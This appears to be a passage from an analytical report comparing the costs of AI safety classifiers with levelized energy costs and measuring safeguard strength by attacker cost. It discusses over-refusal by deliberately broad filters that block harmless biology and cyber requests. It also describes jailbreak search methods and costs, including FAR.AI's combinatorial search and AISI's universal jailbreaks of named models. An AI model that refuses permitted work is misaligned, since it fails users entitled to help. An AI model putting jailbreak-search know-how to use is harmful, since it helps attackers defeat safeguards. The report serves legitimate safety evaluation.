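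### Cost, strength and refusals

The table shows the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Number found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 13 in 695,000 | 0.073% |
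| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

This is close to a constant-quality comparison, since refusals stayed below 0.1% throughout and the rate of vulnerabilities fell. The fall in vulnerabilities is less certain than it looks in the table, though. If the final system had been as easy to break as the first, its testers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence for a fall is stronger when the three later systems are combined. Their testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the first system's rate.

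Anthropic also changed the tests for the last two systems. It raised the maximum reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave the testers practice questions with marking schemes. These changes probably helped the attackers. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that worked on fewer questions, which may have discouraged testers from reporting some that would have counted. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding an attack that answered all eight questions. Nobody in the reward programme found such an attack on the plain cascade either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

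Anthropic has published two refusal rates for the original design, 0.38% and 0.073%. The first comes from Sharma and colleagues' sample of 5,000 conversations, in which 0.38% is only 19 conversations, and the increase was not statistically significant. The second is the share of real traffic refused in the first week after Anthropic deployed a later implementation of the design.

The two versions also used different thresholds. Sharma and colleagues set theirs using WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and allowed up to 0.5% more refusals on its longer conversations and a refusal rate of up to 5% on single questions. The later researchers set theirs to refuse only 0.1% of WildChat. The later version's rules were also broader, covering biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones, which normally means more refusals. Sharma and colleagues' improved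 method refused about 1.74% of traffic when used with the prototype's broader rules. The stricter limit on false alarms therefore seems the most likely reason for the later version's lower refusal rate.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals, from the 0.38% to the final system's 0.05%. The drop from the 0.073% is about a third. The final system refused slightly more than the two before it, so most of the progress after the first redesign was in reducing compute.

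Anthropic also puts the final system's overhead at about 1% of the model's computing. This fits the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is 0.8%. But the 1% is for traffic to Claude Opus 4, while the 23.7% was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a smaller model. A filter that uses 24 units of computing per request adds 24% to a model that uses 100 units, but only 8% to one that uses 300. The table's relative figures avoid this problem because they compare the filters with one another.

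### Where the saving came from

Kavlak and colleagues needed a complicated formula because a panel's cost was the sum of three components. The four filters form a chain, so each step's contribution is the natural logarithm of the new filter's computing use divided by the previous one's, and the contributions add up exactly. Moving to the exchange classifier contributed +0.41, the cascade and newer models −1.69, and the probe −2.07. The total is −3.35, the logarithm of 0.035, which means the last filter uses about 3.5% as much computing as the first.

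Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that updating the second-stage classifier alone cut compute by a factor of three, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade. Replacing the old first stage with the probe removed about 77% of the cascade's compute, which would have brought it from 27.8 down to 6.4. Escalating 5.5% of traffic instead of 10% then brings it to 3.5, which matches the reported figure.

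| Change | Relative cost | Contribution in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier reads the whole exchange | 100 to 150 | +0.41 |
| Newer classifier model and more efficient software | 150 to 50 | −1.10 |
| Cheap first stage | 50 to 27.8 | −0.59 |
| Probe replaces the first stage | 27.8 to 6.4 | −1.47 |
| Less traffic escalated | 6.4 to 3.5 | −0.60 |
| Total | 100 to 3.5 | −3.35 |

The second and third rows are approximate. By the cascade formula, a first stage that uses little compute should have cut computation by a factor of 2.3 rather than 1.8, so at least one of the rounded figures is slightly off. Newer models and software account for between half and two-thirds of the combined reduction in those two rows.

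On a logarithmic scale, every halving counts equally, whether compute falls from 100 to 50 or from 4 to 2. That is a reasonable way to measure technical progress but a poor guide to money saved. The step from 150 to 27.8 saved about 122 units of compute, while the probe saved only about 24. The order of the redesigns also affects how much of the saving is credited to each. Anthropic built a first-stage classifier that used little compute and later discarded it. If its engineers had thought of the probe first, the third row would not exist and the probe would account for nearly all of the saving.

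### What deployment contributed

The biggest savings came from design research. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested probes and cascades on older Claude models, using training data written by other Claude models. Their two-stage designs cut the computing cost more than tenfold without much loss in detection. The tests didn't require any customers, so they count as research rather than learning by doing under Kavlak and colleagues' definitions.

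The second row of the table is harder to classify. Some of that reduction came from using Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that Anthropic would have built anyway, much as solar manufacturers benefited from the chip industry's silicon. Some came from improvements to the software that runs the classifiers, which engineers may well have discovered by operating the earlier systems. If the whole row counts as learning by doing, then learning by doing accounts for 29% of the total reduction, before subtracting the increase from the exchange classifier, but its true share is probably much smaller.

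Red-teaming exposed the weakness that led Anthropic to build the exchange classifier, and exchanges from the reward programme gave its researchers realistic attacks on which to test the probes. These lessons mostly made the filter stronger, but the exchange classifier also raised its computing cost. A company that gets better at finding attacks could easily see its computing costs rise, at least until its researchers find a way to stop them with less computing.

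Researchers used real traffic mainly to measure how long typical requests were, how many the filter refused and how many the probe escalated. They set the main refusal thresholds on WildChat, and Sharma and colleagues used harmless examples from contractors instead of customers' conversations. On a stored set of exchanges, a cascade with a probe had outperformed the Haiku 4.5 classifier while using a hundredth of the compute. But in production the probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, which limits the saving in compute to about 18-fold.

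Deployment may have mattered more as a reason to do the research. Designing a probe costs about the same however many customers the company serves, but the savings grow with every request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues write that the old system's overhead and refusals had limited its use. A growing market also gave solar companies a reason to pay for research. The published record doesn't show how much sooner or harder Anthropic worked on the problem because of its traffic.

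### Why there is no learning rate

Wright's law needs a measure of accumulated experience, and Anthropic hasn't published how many requests its classifiers have screened. If cumulative use doubled n times while the cost fell to 3.5% of its starting level, then:

learning rate = 1 − 0.035^(1/n)

If cumulative use doubled three times, the learning rate is 67%. With five doublings it is 49%, and with ten it is 28%. To match solar's 20%, use would have to double 15 times, or grow about 33,000-fold. Each of these rates fits the compute data perfectly, because the data don't include how much the classifiers had been used at each level of compute.

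Publishing the number of requests would be of limited help. Cumulative use of a new product starts at zero, so the number of doublings depends heavily on when the count begins. If a filter screens the same number of requests every day, cumulative use doubles almost five times between the end of its first day and the end of its first month, but fewer than four times over the next eleven months. An analyst who started the curve a few weeks later could get a very different learning rate from the same costs.

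It is also unclear whether experience with earlier filters helps engineers build later ones. Screening chemistry requests in 2025 may not have helped them build a probe for another model. The published computing overhead also falls in steps, each coinciding with a redesign. Better evidence of learning by doing would be a gradual fall in the overhead of a single design as it screened more requests, with the hardware, refusal rate and strength against attack held fixed. Anthropic hasn't published such figures.

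### Other developers

Google DeepMind arrived at a similar design. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Checking every request with a language model as capable as the one being checked could double the cost of a service. A probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model. A cascade that used Gemini Flash only when the probe's result was uncertain made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since put such probes into production.

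The fiftyfold saving compares two methods at the same date, so it doesn't show a decline over time. It also depends on how errors are weighted. Kramár and colleagues gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, because real attacks are rare. On that measure, their chosen probe was only a little worse than Flash, with an error of 2.64% against 2.04%. But the probe missed 42% of the attacks that an automated red-teaming program had disguised, while Flash missed 21%, so someone concerned mainly with determined attackers would not consider the two equivalent.

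Probes that are cheap to run can still be expensive to train. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. Training another type of probe on long prompts largely solved the problem but made training 22 times as expensive. New probe designs did nearly as well after training only on short prompts, so design research again lowered the cost. AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better programs, found one of these designs.

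OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes two tiers of checks for biology. The first is a fast classifier that determines whether the content is about biology. If it is, a second check runs that uses more computing, so the total computing depends on how many of OpenAI's customers ask about biology. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of harm instead, which should let it pass more harmless biology questions without a second check. OpenAI also follows up blocked responses with automated review and, where necessary, human review, which takes staff time as well as computing. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an overhead figure comparable to Anthropic's 1%.

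### Safeguards on newer models

By September 2026 Anthropic was also using the probe-and-classifier design against cyberattacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a probe that escalates any traffic it flags as related to cybersecurity. Many customers use Claude for programming, so this could be a much larger share of traffic than the 5.5% escalated for weapons. The second stage uses nearly all of the design's computation, so doubling the share escalated would roughly double the total. Each new domain with its own second-stage classifier would add more. The January figure of about 1% covers one set of dangers, and there seems to be no newer figure for all of a model's filters combined.

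Anthropic accepted more refusals as its models became more dangerous. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its safeguards passed users to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions, according to The Hacker News (2026). That figure includes correct blocks, and a session can contain many requests, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.05%. Anthropic's design choices are clearer evidence that the filters became more intrusive. For cybersecurity, Anthropic deliberately widened the "safety margin", the band of probably harmless requests that it blocks to be sure of catching harmful ones. It also blocked almost all biology requests at launch.

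Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August a new biology classifier reduced these switches to a weaker model by about 85% on biology-related requests. Staff had spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asking experts for comments and retraining the classifier. Some of the reduction probably came from experience with a released product. But Anthropic had started with a filter it knew was far too broad so that it could release the model weeks or months sooner. The 85% therefore reflects both real progress and the removal of deliberate caution, as the learning rate for catalytic systems did when analysts stopped assuming that a catalyst would last only a year.

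## Levelized cost of electricity and the full cost of a safeguard

Anthropic's figure of about 1% covers only the computing that its weapons filters use. It leaves out the harmless questions from biologists that the filters refuse and the weeks that staff spend rewriting the filters' rules. The levelized cost of electricity, the number energy analysts most often use to compare power plants, also leaves out some costs, and analysts have developed several ways to correct it.

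### How to calculate a levelized cost

A plant's levelized cost is its lifetime discounted cost divided by its lifetime discounted output:

levelized cost = Σ [cost in year t ÷ (1 + r)^t] ÷ Σ [output in year t ÷ (1 + r)^t]

Here r is the discount rate, the yearly return that investors require, and Σ is the sum over every year from the start of construction to the end of the plant's life. The result is the constant price per unit of electricity at which the plant would cover all its costs and pay investors that return.

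If upkeep and output are the same every year, the formula becomes:

levelized cost = (building cost × k + yearly upkeep) ÷ yearly output

The factor k equals r ÷ [1 − (1 + r)^(−n)], where n is the plant's life in years. It turns the cost of building the plant into equal yearly payments, like those on a mortgage.

Suppose a solar plant costs $1,000 per kilowatt to build, lasts 25 years and needs $15 per kilowatt a year in upkeep, and the discount rate is 7%. The capital recovery factor k is then 0.0858, so annual payments are $85.81 per kilowatt, and upkeep brings the total to $100.81. At a capacity factor of 25%, the plant produces a quarter of what it would at full power all year, or 2,190 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt. The levelized cost is therefore about $46 per megawatt-hour, close to the global average of $44 that Dardour and Zamora (2026) give for large solar plants completed in 2025.

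Most of a solar plant's cost comes at the start, so the cost of its electricity depends heavily on the discount rate. The same plant's electricity costs 3.6 cents per kilowatt-hour at a rate of 4% and 5.7 cents at 10%. In *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026), the investment bank Lazard shows its average for large American solar plants rising from $36 per megawatt-hour in 2021 to $69 in 2026. Lazard attributes the rise to higher capital costs, interest rates and tariffs, among other things. Panels on the world market got much cheaper over the same period.

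### Equal costs and unequal value

American power companies began using levelized cost when regulators set their prices and wanted a simple rule for choosing between plants. They mostly used it to compare coal, gas and nuclear plants that would run nearly all the time, so a megawatt-hour was worth about the same from any of them. Wind and solar plants produce electricity when the weather allows, and the price of electricity can change enormously from hour to hour.

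Joskow (2010), in *Comparing the Costs of Intermittent and Dispatchable Electricity Generating Technologies*, used an invented example to show that two plants with almost the same levelized cost can earn different profits. Electricity sells for $90 per megawatt-hour during 3,000 peak hours a year and $40 the rest of the time. One plant is dispatchable, which means its operators can run it when they choose. It runs for 90% of the year and closes for maintenance only when prices are low. The other depends on the weather and has a capacity factor of 30%. How their profits compare depends on when the second plant produces its electricity.

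| Plant | Sold at the peak price | Levelized cost per MWh | Average revenue per MWh | Yearly profit per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatchable | 3,000 of 7,884 MWh | $58.1 | $59.0 | $7,680 |
| Weather-dependent, off-peak only | 0 of 2,628 MWh | $57.1 | $40.0 | −$44,880 |
| Weather-dependent, mostly off-peak | 500 of 2,628 MWh | $57.1 | $49.5 | −$19,880 |
| Weather-dependent, peak only | 2,628 of 2,628 MWh | $57.1 | $90.0 | $86,520 |

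The second row resembles a wind farm where the wind blows mainly at night, and the last is an extreme version of a solar plant. A power company that bought the cheapest electricity by levelized cost would have no preference between them. Joskow points out that a megawatt of the dispatchable plant earns over four times as much as a megawatt of the night-time wind farm. Most of that gap comes from the dispatchable plant producing three times as much electricity, which levelized cost already takes into account. Levelized cost doesn't take into account that the dispatchable plant also earns about 1.5 times as much per megawatt-hour.

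The example adds a single megawatt to a large grid, so prices stay the same. If a country builds a lot of solar power, the midday price falls and each new solar plant is worth less than the last.

### The cost to the rest of the grid

Ueckerdt, Hirth and colleagues (2013), in *System LCOE*, proposed adding these effects to a plant's levelized cost of electricity (LCOE). Their measure is the LCOE plus the system cost, which is the cost that a power source adds or saves in the rest of the grid.

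The system cost of wind is how much more the rest of the electricity system, meaning all the other plants and equipment, costs than it would if its cost had fallen in proportion to its output. Suppose a country uses 100 megawatt-hours, which cost €7,000 to supply without wind. If wind farms provide 30 of them, the rest of the system supplies 70% as much electricity as before, so a proportional cost would be €4,900. If it actually costs €5,500, the system cost of wind is €600, or €20 per megawatt-hour of wind. This is an average, whereas System LCOE uses the system cost of adding one more unit of wind, which is usually higher.

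The system cost has three parts:

- Profile costs arise because wind and sunshine don't follow demand. The grid still needs almost as many other plants for calm winter evenings, but they run for fewer hours, and on some windy or sunny days the grid has more electricity than it can use.
- Balancing costs come from forecasting errors. If the wind drops unexpectedly, other plants have to change their output at short notice.
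- Grid costs are for new power lines to distant wind farms and for managing congestion on existing lines.

Ueckerdt and colleagues estimated these costs for a typical European system, using German data on demand and weather-dependent output. When wind supplied little of the electricity, its system cost was slightly negative, meaning it reduced costs in the rest of the grid. At a 40% share, the system cost reached €60 per megawatt-hour, as much as the levelized cost of the wind power itself. Profile costs made up most of the system cost.

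That estimate is probably too high for a grid built today. In the model, power companies could replace some of their coal and nuclear plants with gas plants that are cheaper to leave idle, but they couldn't add batteries. *24/7 Renewables* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) reports that the cost of grid batteries fell by 93% between 2010 and 2024. The system cost still depends on how much wind and solar power a grid already has, so no single estimate applies everywhere.

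### Corrections and recent figures

Government agencies have also adopted corrections to levelized cost. The US Energy Information Administration, or EIA, estimates how much revenue a plant could earn by replacing other sources of electricity and divides it by the levelized cost. A ratio above one means the plant is worth building. In *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), onshore wind farms and solar plants opening in 2031 have nearly the same average levelized cost, at $57 and $58 per megawatt-hour. But in the agency's model, companies build hardly any solar power that year and far more wind, because wind is worth more in some regions.

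The IEA adjusts the cost directly:

value-adjusted cost = levelized cost + (E̅ − E) + (C̅ − C) + (F̅ − F)

E is the value of the plant's energy per megawatt-hour, C is the value of its capacity at times of high demand, and F is the value of its flexibility. The letters with bars are averages for the whole system. If the $46 solar plant's energy, capacity and flexibility are worth $10, $6 and $2 less than average, its value-adjusted cost is $64. A plant that runs only at peak times has a high levelized cost, but the adjustment lowers it. The formula leaves out the cost of power lines and includes pollution only where it has a price.

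Other analysts look at the cost of firming solar power, which means making it more dependable. The table gives recent estimates in dollars per megawatt-hour.

| Estimate | Solar alone | With firming or storage | What the extra money buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dardour and colleagues, sunny sites in Brazil, India, Australia and South Africa | 29–39 | 65–82 | Steady output that meets 95% of a constant demand |
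| Dardour and colleagues, Las Vegas | 43 | 113 | The same |
| EIA, US average for 2031 | 58 | 94 | A four-hour battery |
| Lazard, US range | 40–98 | 61–156 | A battery |
| Lazard, Texas | 73 | 135 | Backup capacity for the hours when shortages are likeliest |
| Lazard, the mid-Atlantic grid PJM | 86 | 123 | The same |

Firming can change which plant looks cheaper. Solar power costs less in Texas than in the PJM region before firming but more afterwards, because of the price of backup. Lazard's figures imply that each kilowatt of backup costs about twice as much in Texas, after subtracting what it would earn by selling electricity. That outweighs the smaller amount of backup that solar needs there. Grid operators count 17% of a new solar plant's capacity as dependable in Texas when the risk of a shortage is greatest, compared with 12% in PJM.

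The estimates also use different definitions of firming. The Las Vegas figure is for a plant that has to supply a constant load almost by itself, which might suit a remote data centre. Dardour and colleagues stress that no power system needs every plant to do this, because plants in different places can make up for one another's shortfalls. They treat their figures as an upper limit on the cost of managing solar power's uneven output.

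Despite these problems, analysts still use levelized cost. *Beyond LCOE*, a report from the greenhouse gas research programme IEAGHG, notes that experts have known its weaknesses since the early 1990s but that no alternative has become the clear replacement. The alternatives need complicated models or a lot of data, or are hard for outsiders to check. Lazard describes levelized cost as a benchmarking tool rather than a planning tool, which seems right. It works well for comparing two solar plants on the same grid, or two nuclear plants that will both run all year. Joskow also accepts it for plants that produce electricity at the same times.

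### What inference overhead leaves out

Inference overhead is the closest thing a safeguard has to a levelized cost. It is a simple measure of direct cost that engineers can use to compare two versions of a filter that stop the same attacks and refuse the same requests. It is a poor way to compare a filter with refusal training, because refusal training adds almost no computing to each answer but can make the model less capable.

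Inference overhead also covers less than levelized cost, which includes the cost of building the power plant. A filter's overhead includes only the computing it uses while the model answers, so it is more like the plant's fuel bill.

A hypothetical example shows how much a safeguard's costs other than computing could matter. Suppose a model answers a billion requests at a computing cost of 1 cent each, or $10 million in total. A filter with an overhead of 1% adds $100,000. Suppose the filter also refuses 0.05% of the requests, all of them harmless, and each refusal costs the user 50 cents in lost value. Those 500,000 refusals cost users $250,000, two and a half times the cost of the filter's computing. The 1% and 0.05% match Anthropic's published rates for its cascade with a probe, but the other numbers are invented.

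The result depends on the figure of 50 cents per refusal. If a refusal costs the user less than 20 cents, computing is the larger expense. Some of the refused requests will also be real attempts at misuse, which the filter is supposed to block. Counting 50 cents for each harmless request refused, refusals still cost more than computing as long as over 40% of the refused requests are harmless.

An average loss of 50 cents per user could also mean that every user loses a minute rewording a question, or that 99 in 100 lose nothing and the other, a vaccine researcher, loses $50 worth of work. A refusal rate gives all of these people equal weight, just as levelized cost gives a megawatt-hour at midnight the same weight as one at the evening peak. If most of the loss falls on a few researchers, the company could reduce it by helping them, without changing the filter for anyone else.

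Anthropic's original design would have cost $2.37 million in computing and $365,000 in refusals, based on an overhead of 23.7% and a refusal rate of 0.073%, which come from two slightly different versions of that design. Computing makes up 87% of that total, compared with 29% for the newer system. Ueckerdt and colleagues made a similar point about wind power, where the system cost becomes relatively more important as turbines get cheaper. A company that has cut its filter's computing overhead to 1% can save at most that 1%, so it would probably gain more by reducing refusals.

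Refusals matter even more with broader filters. If a company also screened for cyberattacks and refused 1% of all requests, then at 50 cents per refusal, the loss would be $5 million, or half the cost of running the model. Sending those users to a weaker model instead would reduce the loss.

### The other costs of a safeguard

Training data and red-teaming are up-front costs of a safeguard, like the cost of building a power plant. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking Anthropic's prototype. At an assumed $100 an hour, their time was worth $472,000, more than the combined cost of refusals and computing in the illustrative account. Anthropic offered rewards for attacks instead of hourly pay, so the participants probably bore much of this cost themselves. A full account has to state whether it covers costs only to the company or to everyone.

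The cost of developing a safeguard, like the cost of building a power plant, has to be spread over its useful life. Suppose a filter costs $2 million to develop. If it lasts for one year and a billion requests, development adds 0.2 cents to each request, which is 20 times the cost of the filter's computing. If a new jailbreak forces the company to replace the filter after six months, the development cost per request doubles. Solar investors can reasonably assume that panels will last 25 years, but nobody knows in advance how long a filter will last.

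Each case the filter sends to a human reviewer adds to the cost. Reviewing one in every hundred refusals in the account, at ten minutes each and $60 an hour, would add $50,000. A filter that uses less computing but flags more innocent people could easily cost more overall.

The cost of a launch delay is harder to estimate. While a company finishes its safeguards, it loses revenue and its customers go without a better model. Companies can shorten the delay by accepting more refusals, as Anthropic did when it released Claude Fable 5 with a biology filter that it knew was too broad. Evaluating that decision requires counting both the cost of the extra refusals and the savings from launching sooner.

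A company can also set up an access programme that lets legitimate experts, such as biologists, use a model with fewer restrictions. This recovers some of the value lost to refusals, but staff have to check applicants' identities and watch for stolen accounts, and experts lose time applying. Some people with good reasons for their questions will never apply or won't have the right credentials.

Finally, some misuse moves to other companies' models when a filter blocks it, and some of those models have safeguards that are easier to defeat. This reduces the filter's benefit rather than adding to its cost. Ueckerdt and colleagues have a formula for a similar problem, in which the grid can't use part of a wind farm's output. If a share γ is wasted, the cost of each useful unit is the original cost divided by 1 − γ, so wasting 20% raises the cost by a quarter. Similarly, if half of the attackers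 whom a filter stops get equally good help elsewhere, the cost of each attack it prevents doubles. If the other model is much less capable, the filter still prevents some of the harm.

### What developers publish

Anthropic has published more about the cost of its filters than most developers, but its figures cover only part of the full cost. The last column of the table lists figures that developers don't appear to have published.

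| Cost | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Anthropic's overhead of about 1% for one set of weapons filters | The total for all of a model's filters, and a comparable figure from OpenAI |
| Over-refusals | Anthropic's share of real traffic refused, and developers' tests on harmless prompts | The harmless share of real refusals, and what users lost |
| Training data and red-teaming | Anthropic's estimates of testers' hours, and its maximum rewards | Total spending |
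| Human review | OpenAI's statement that people review some blocked responses | The number of cases and the staff time |
| Launch delay | Anthropic's statement that a broad filter saved weeks or months | The value of the time saved or lost |
| Access programmes | No cost figures | Staff time, and the number of experts wrongly turned away |
| Misuse that moves elsewhere | No measured rate | How often blocked attackers succeed with another model |

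A developer could fill some of these gaps fairly cheaply. It presumably knows what it spends on reviewers and red-teaming. To estimate over-refusals, staff could read a random sample of refused requests, with privacy protections, and judge how many were harmless. They could also ask some of the users what they did next. The 50-cent figure is probably too high if most reworded the question and got an answer within a minute, and far too low if many gave up on a day's work.

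Misuse that moves to other models would remain hard to measure. A company can see that someone stopped sending dangerous requests, but it usually can't tell whether that person gave up or went to a competitor.

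## Attacker cost as a measure of safety

Attacker cost is the money or expert time someone needs to defeat a safeguard. It is one way to measure how much protection a safeguard provides, which a developer can't learn by adding up the safeguard's own costs. Dollars and hours are familiar units, and a safeguard that costs $10,000 to break sounds better than one that costs $100. Computer security researchers have measured strength this way for decades and ran into most of the method's problems before AI developers did.

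### Cost to break in computer security

Cryptographers measure a cipher's strength by the number of steps the best known attack takes. DES, an American encryption standard from the 1970s, has 2^56 possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days. By 2006 German researchers could do it in about nine days with a machine that cost roughly $10,000. The cipher was the same, but computing had become cheaper. Cryptographers count the steps separately from the price of each step, so they can distinguish a weaker cipher from cheaper computing.

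Cryptographers' count of the computing steps needed to break an encryption method covers only the attacks they know about. SIKE, a method that the US government was considering as a future standard, seemed far too hard for any computer to break until 2022, when two mathematicians published an attack that broke one version in about an hour on a single processor core. The count also leaves out attacks such as stealing the key or bribing the person who holds it.

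Ordinary software has nothing like a key length, so in 2002 the computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed using a market to measure the cost of an attack. A company would offer a reward for any new flaw in its product and raise it until somebody claimed it. If someone hands over a flaw for $5,000, it probably cost them less than that to find. If nobody claims $50,000, the next flaw probably costs more than that to find. This method covers every kind of attack, including those the company hasn't thought of, and it includes the cost of the attacker's skill. But it works only if enough skilled people know about the reward, trust the company to pay and can't sell the flaw for more elsewhere.

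Many companies now run bug bounties, a looser version of this idea because the company usually fixes the reward in advance. If nobody claims a bounty, the product may be secure, or the reward may be too small to interest anyone. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's offers of up to $35,000 for jailbreaks.

Brokers also buy flaws and resell them, mostly to governments. The prices they pay depend on demand as well as difficulty. In 2019 the broker Zerodium raised its top price for an attack on Android phones to $2.5 million and cut some of its prices for iPhone attacks, saying that sellers had flooded the market. The price alone is therefore a poor guide to what an attack costs to develop, as it is for solar panels during a glut.

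### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures attacker cost in expert time. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart. For each, an expert searched for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to requests about biological misuse. The search took 10 minutes on the earlier system and over 7 hours on the later one, about 40 times as long.

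That comparison mixes two kinds of work. For the first system, the expert found and applied a flaw that was already public, so the 10 minutes don't include the time it took to discover the flaw. For the second, the expert had to invent a new jailbreak. If someone published that jailbreak and the developer didn't fix the flaw, the next attacker might also need only minutes. The comparison also relies on one result per system, and because AISI doesn't name the systems, they could come from different companies. Even so, forcing experts to invent something new is an improvement, and a novice would presumably take much longer.

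AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, and more capable models weren't reliably harder to break. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, with the success rate of attacks on them from a public competition. The R² was 0.097, so capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes most of the variation to how much effort companies put into their defences, so a developer can't assume its safeguards will improve just because its models do.

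Cyber safeguards have not shown the same progress as those for biology. In 2026 AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for that model in every round of testing, often within hours, and that they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to fix each one, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

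Outsiders would probably have taken longer, because OpenAI let AISI see the exact wording of its policy, the reasoning of the AI model that monitors conversations, and live feedback from the classifiers. OpenAI also ran its own automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used over 700,000 GPU hours, or about $1 million at an assumed $1.50 an hour. With the safeguards on, the best jailbreak from this search let the model being tested complete 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, compared with 83% when nothing blocked it. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, that fell to zero.

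The experts at AISI got further for much less money. At an assumed $200 an hour, their six hours on GPT-5.5 cost $1,200. The cost of breaking a safeguard therefore depends heavily on who is attacking, what method they use and what they can see.

### FAR.AI's dollar figures

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in California, has tried to measure attacker cost in dollars. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested four leading models with the same toolkit (*AI Security Leaderboard*). They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 candidates. An experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for another 500. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 dangerous requests in any one of five domains.

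The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The red-teamer's smaller set produced 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither set produced any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The random search cost an average of $58 per universal jailbreak found for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

These averages are useful for comparison, but an attacker needs only one jailbreak. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what it would cost to find the first:

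cost to break = price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate

The price per attempt comes from what the developer charges for the text the model reads and writes. The number of candidate jailbreaks the attacker tries depends on how many of them work, and the number of attempts per candidate depends on how the attacker tests them. In the main version, the attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. The attacker tests the remaining candidates on 103 requests in total, which is enough to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time.

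Suppose each attempt costs 5 cents. The first test takes 8 attempts per candidate, and the 10% of candidates that pass it get 95 more attempts in the second test. The average candidate therefore takes 8 + 0.10 × 95 = 17.5 attempts. If 2% of all candidates pass both tests, the attacker needs 50 candidates on average to find one that does, and spends $0.05 × 50 × 17.5, or about $44. An attacker who didn't use the first test to drop candidates would make all 103 attempts on each one and spend about $258.

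The full formula also gives a higher attacker cost when the successful candidates resemble one another, on the reasoning that ten variations on one idea amount to a single weakness. That makes sense for an attacker with a different collection of candidates, which might not include the idea. But an attacker drawing at random from FAR.AI's own collection would find one of the ten just as quickly if all ten were different.

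The formula gives these costs for the attacker who uses both tests:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | Over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | Over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | Over $14,200 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

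The simple averages and the formula give different answers about where Grok is weakest. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives Grok an average of $24 for cyber, the lowest of any domain, but under the formula cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed. The formula gives less weight to jailbreaks that are similar to one another or only just qualify, which probably explains the difference. The announcement also describes the $58 attack as working in every domain, but in the technical results neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok in biology.

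The exact dollar amounts depend on choices that have little to do with the models. The second test could take from 21 to 441 attempts, depending on how certain the attacker wants to be, and the cost changes roughly in proportion. Requiring a jailbreak to work on a larger share of requests lowers the estimated cost, which is odd for a measure of difficulty. This happens because fewer candidates reach the confirmation stage and confirming each one takes fewer attempts. The order of the models stayed the same in all of these checks, so the ranking is much more reliable than the dollar amounts.

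When people checked 600 responses by hand, they found that FAR.AI's automated grader had missed about 24% of the successful attacks. At that rate, a jailbreak that actually worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fail to qualify as universal. The searches probably missed some universal jailbreaks, so the true costs for Grok and Gemini are likely to be lower than those in the table.

### A lower bound is not a price

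The $14,200 figure for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a lower bound based on a statistical rule. If none of n candidates works, the true success rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 1,000 failures, at most 3 candidates in 1,000 are likely to work, so an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average, which would cost $14,200. If FAR.AI had tested 2,000 candidates and none had worked, the bound would have doubled, even though the safeguards would have been no stronger.

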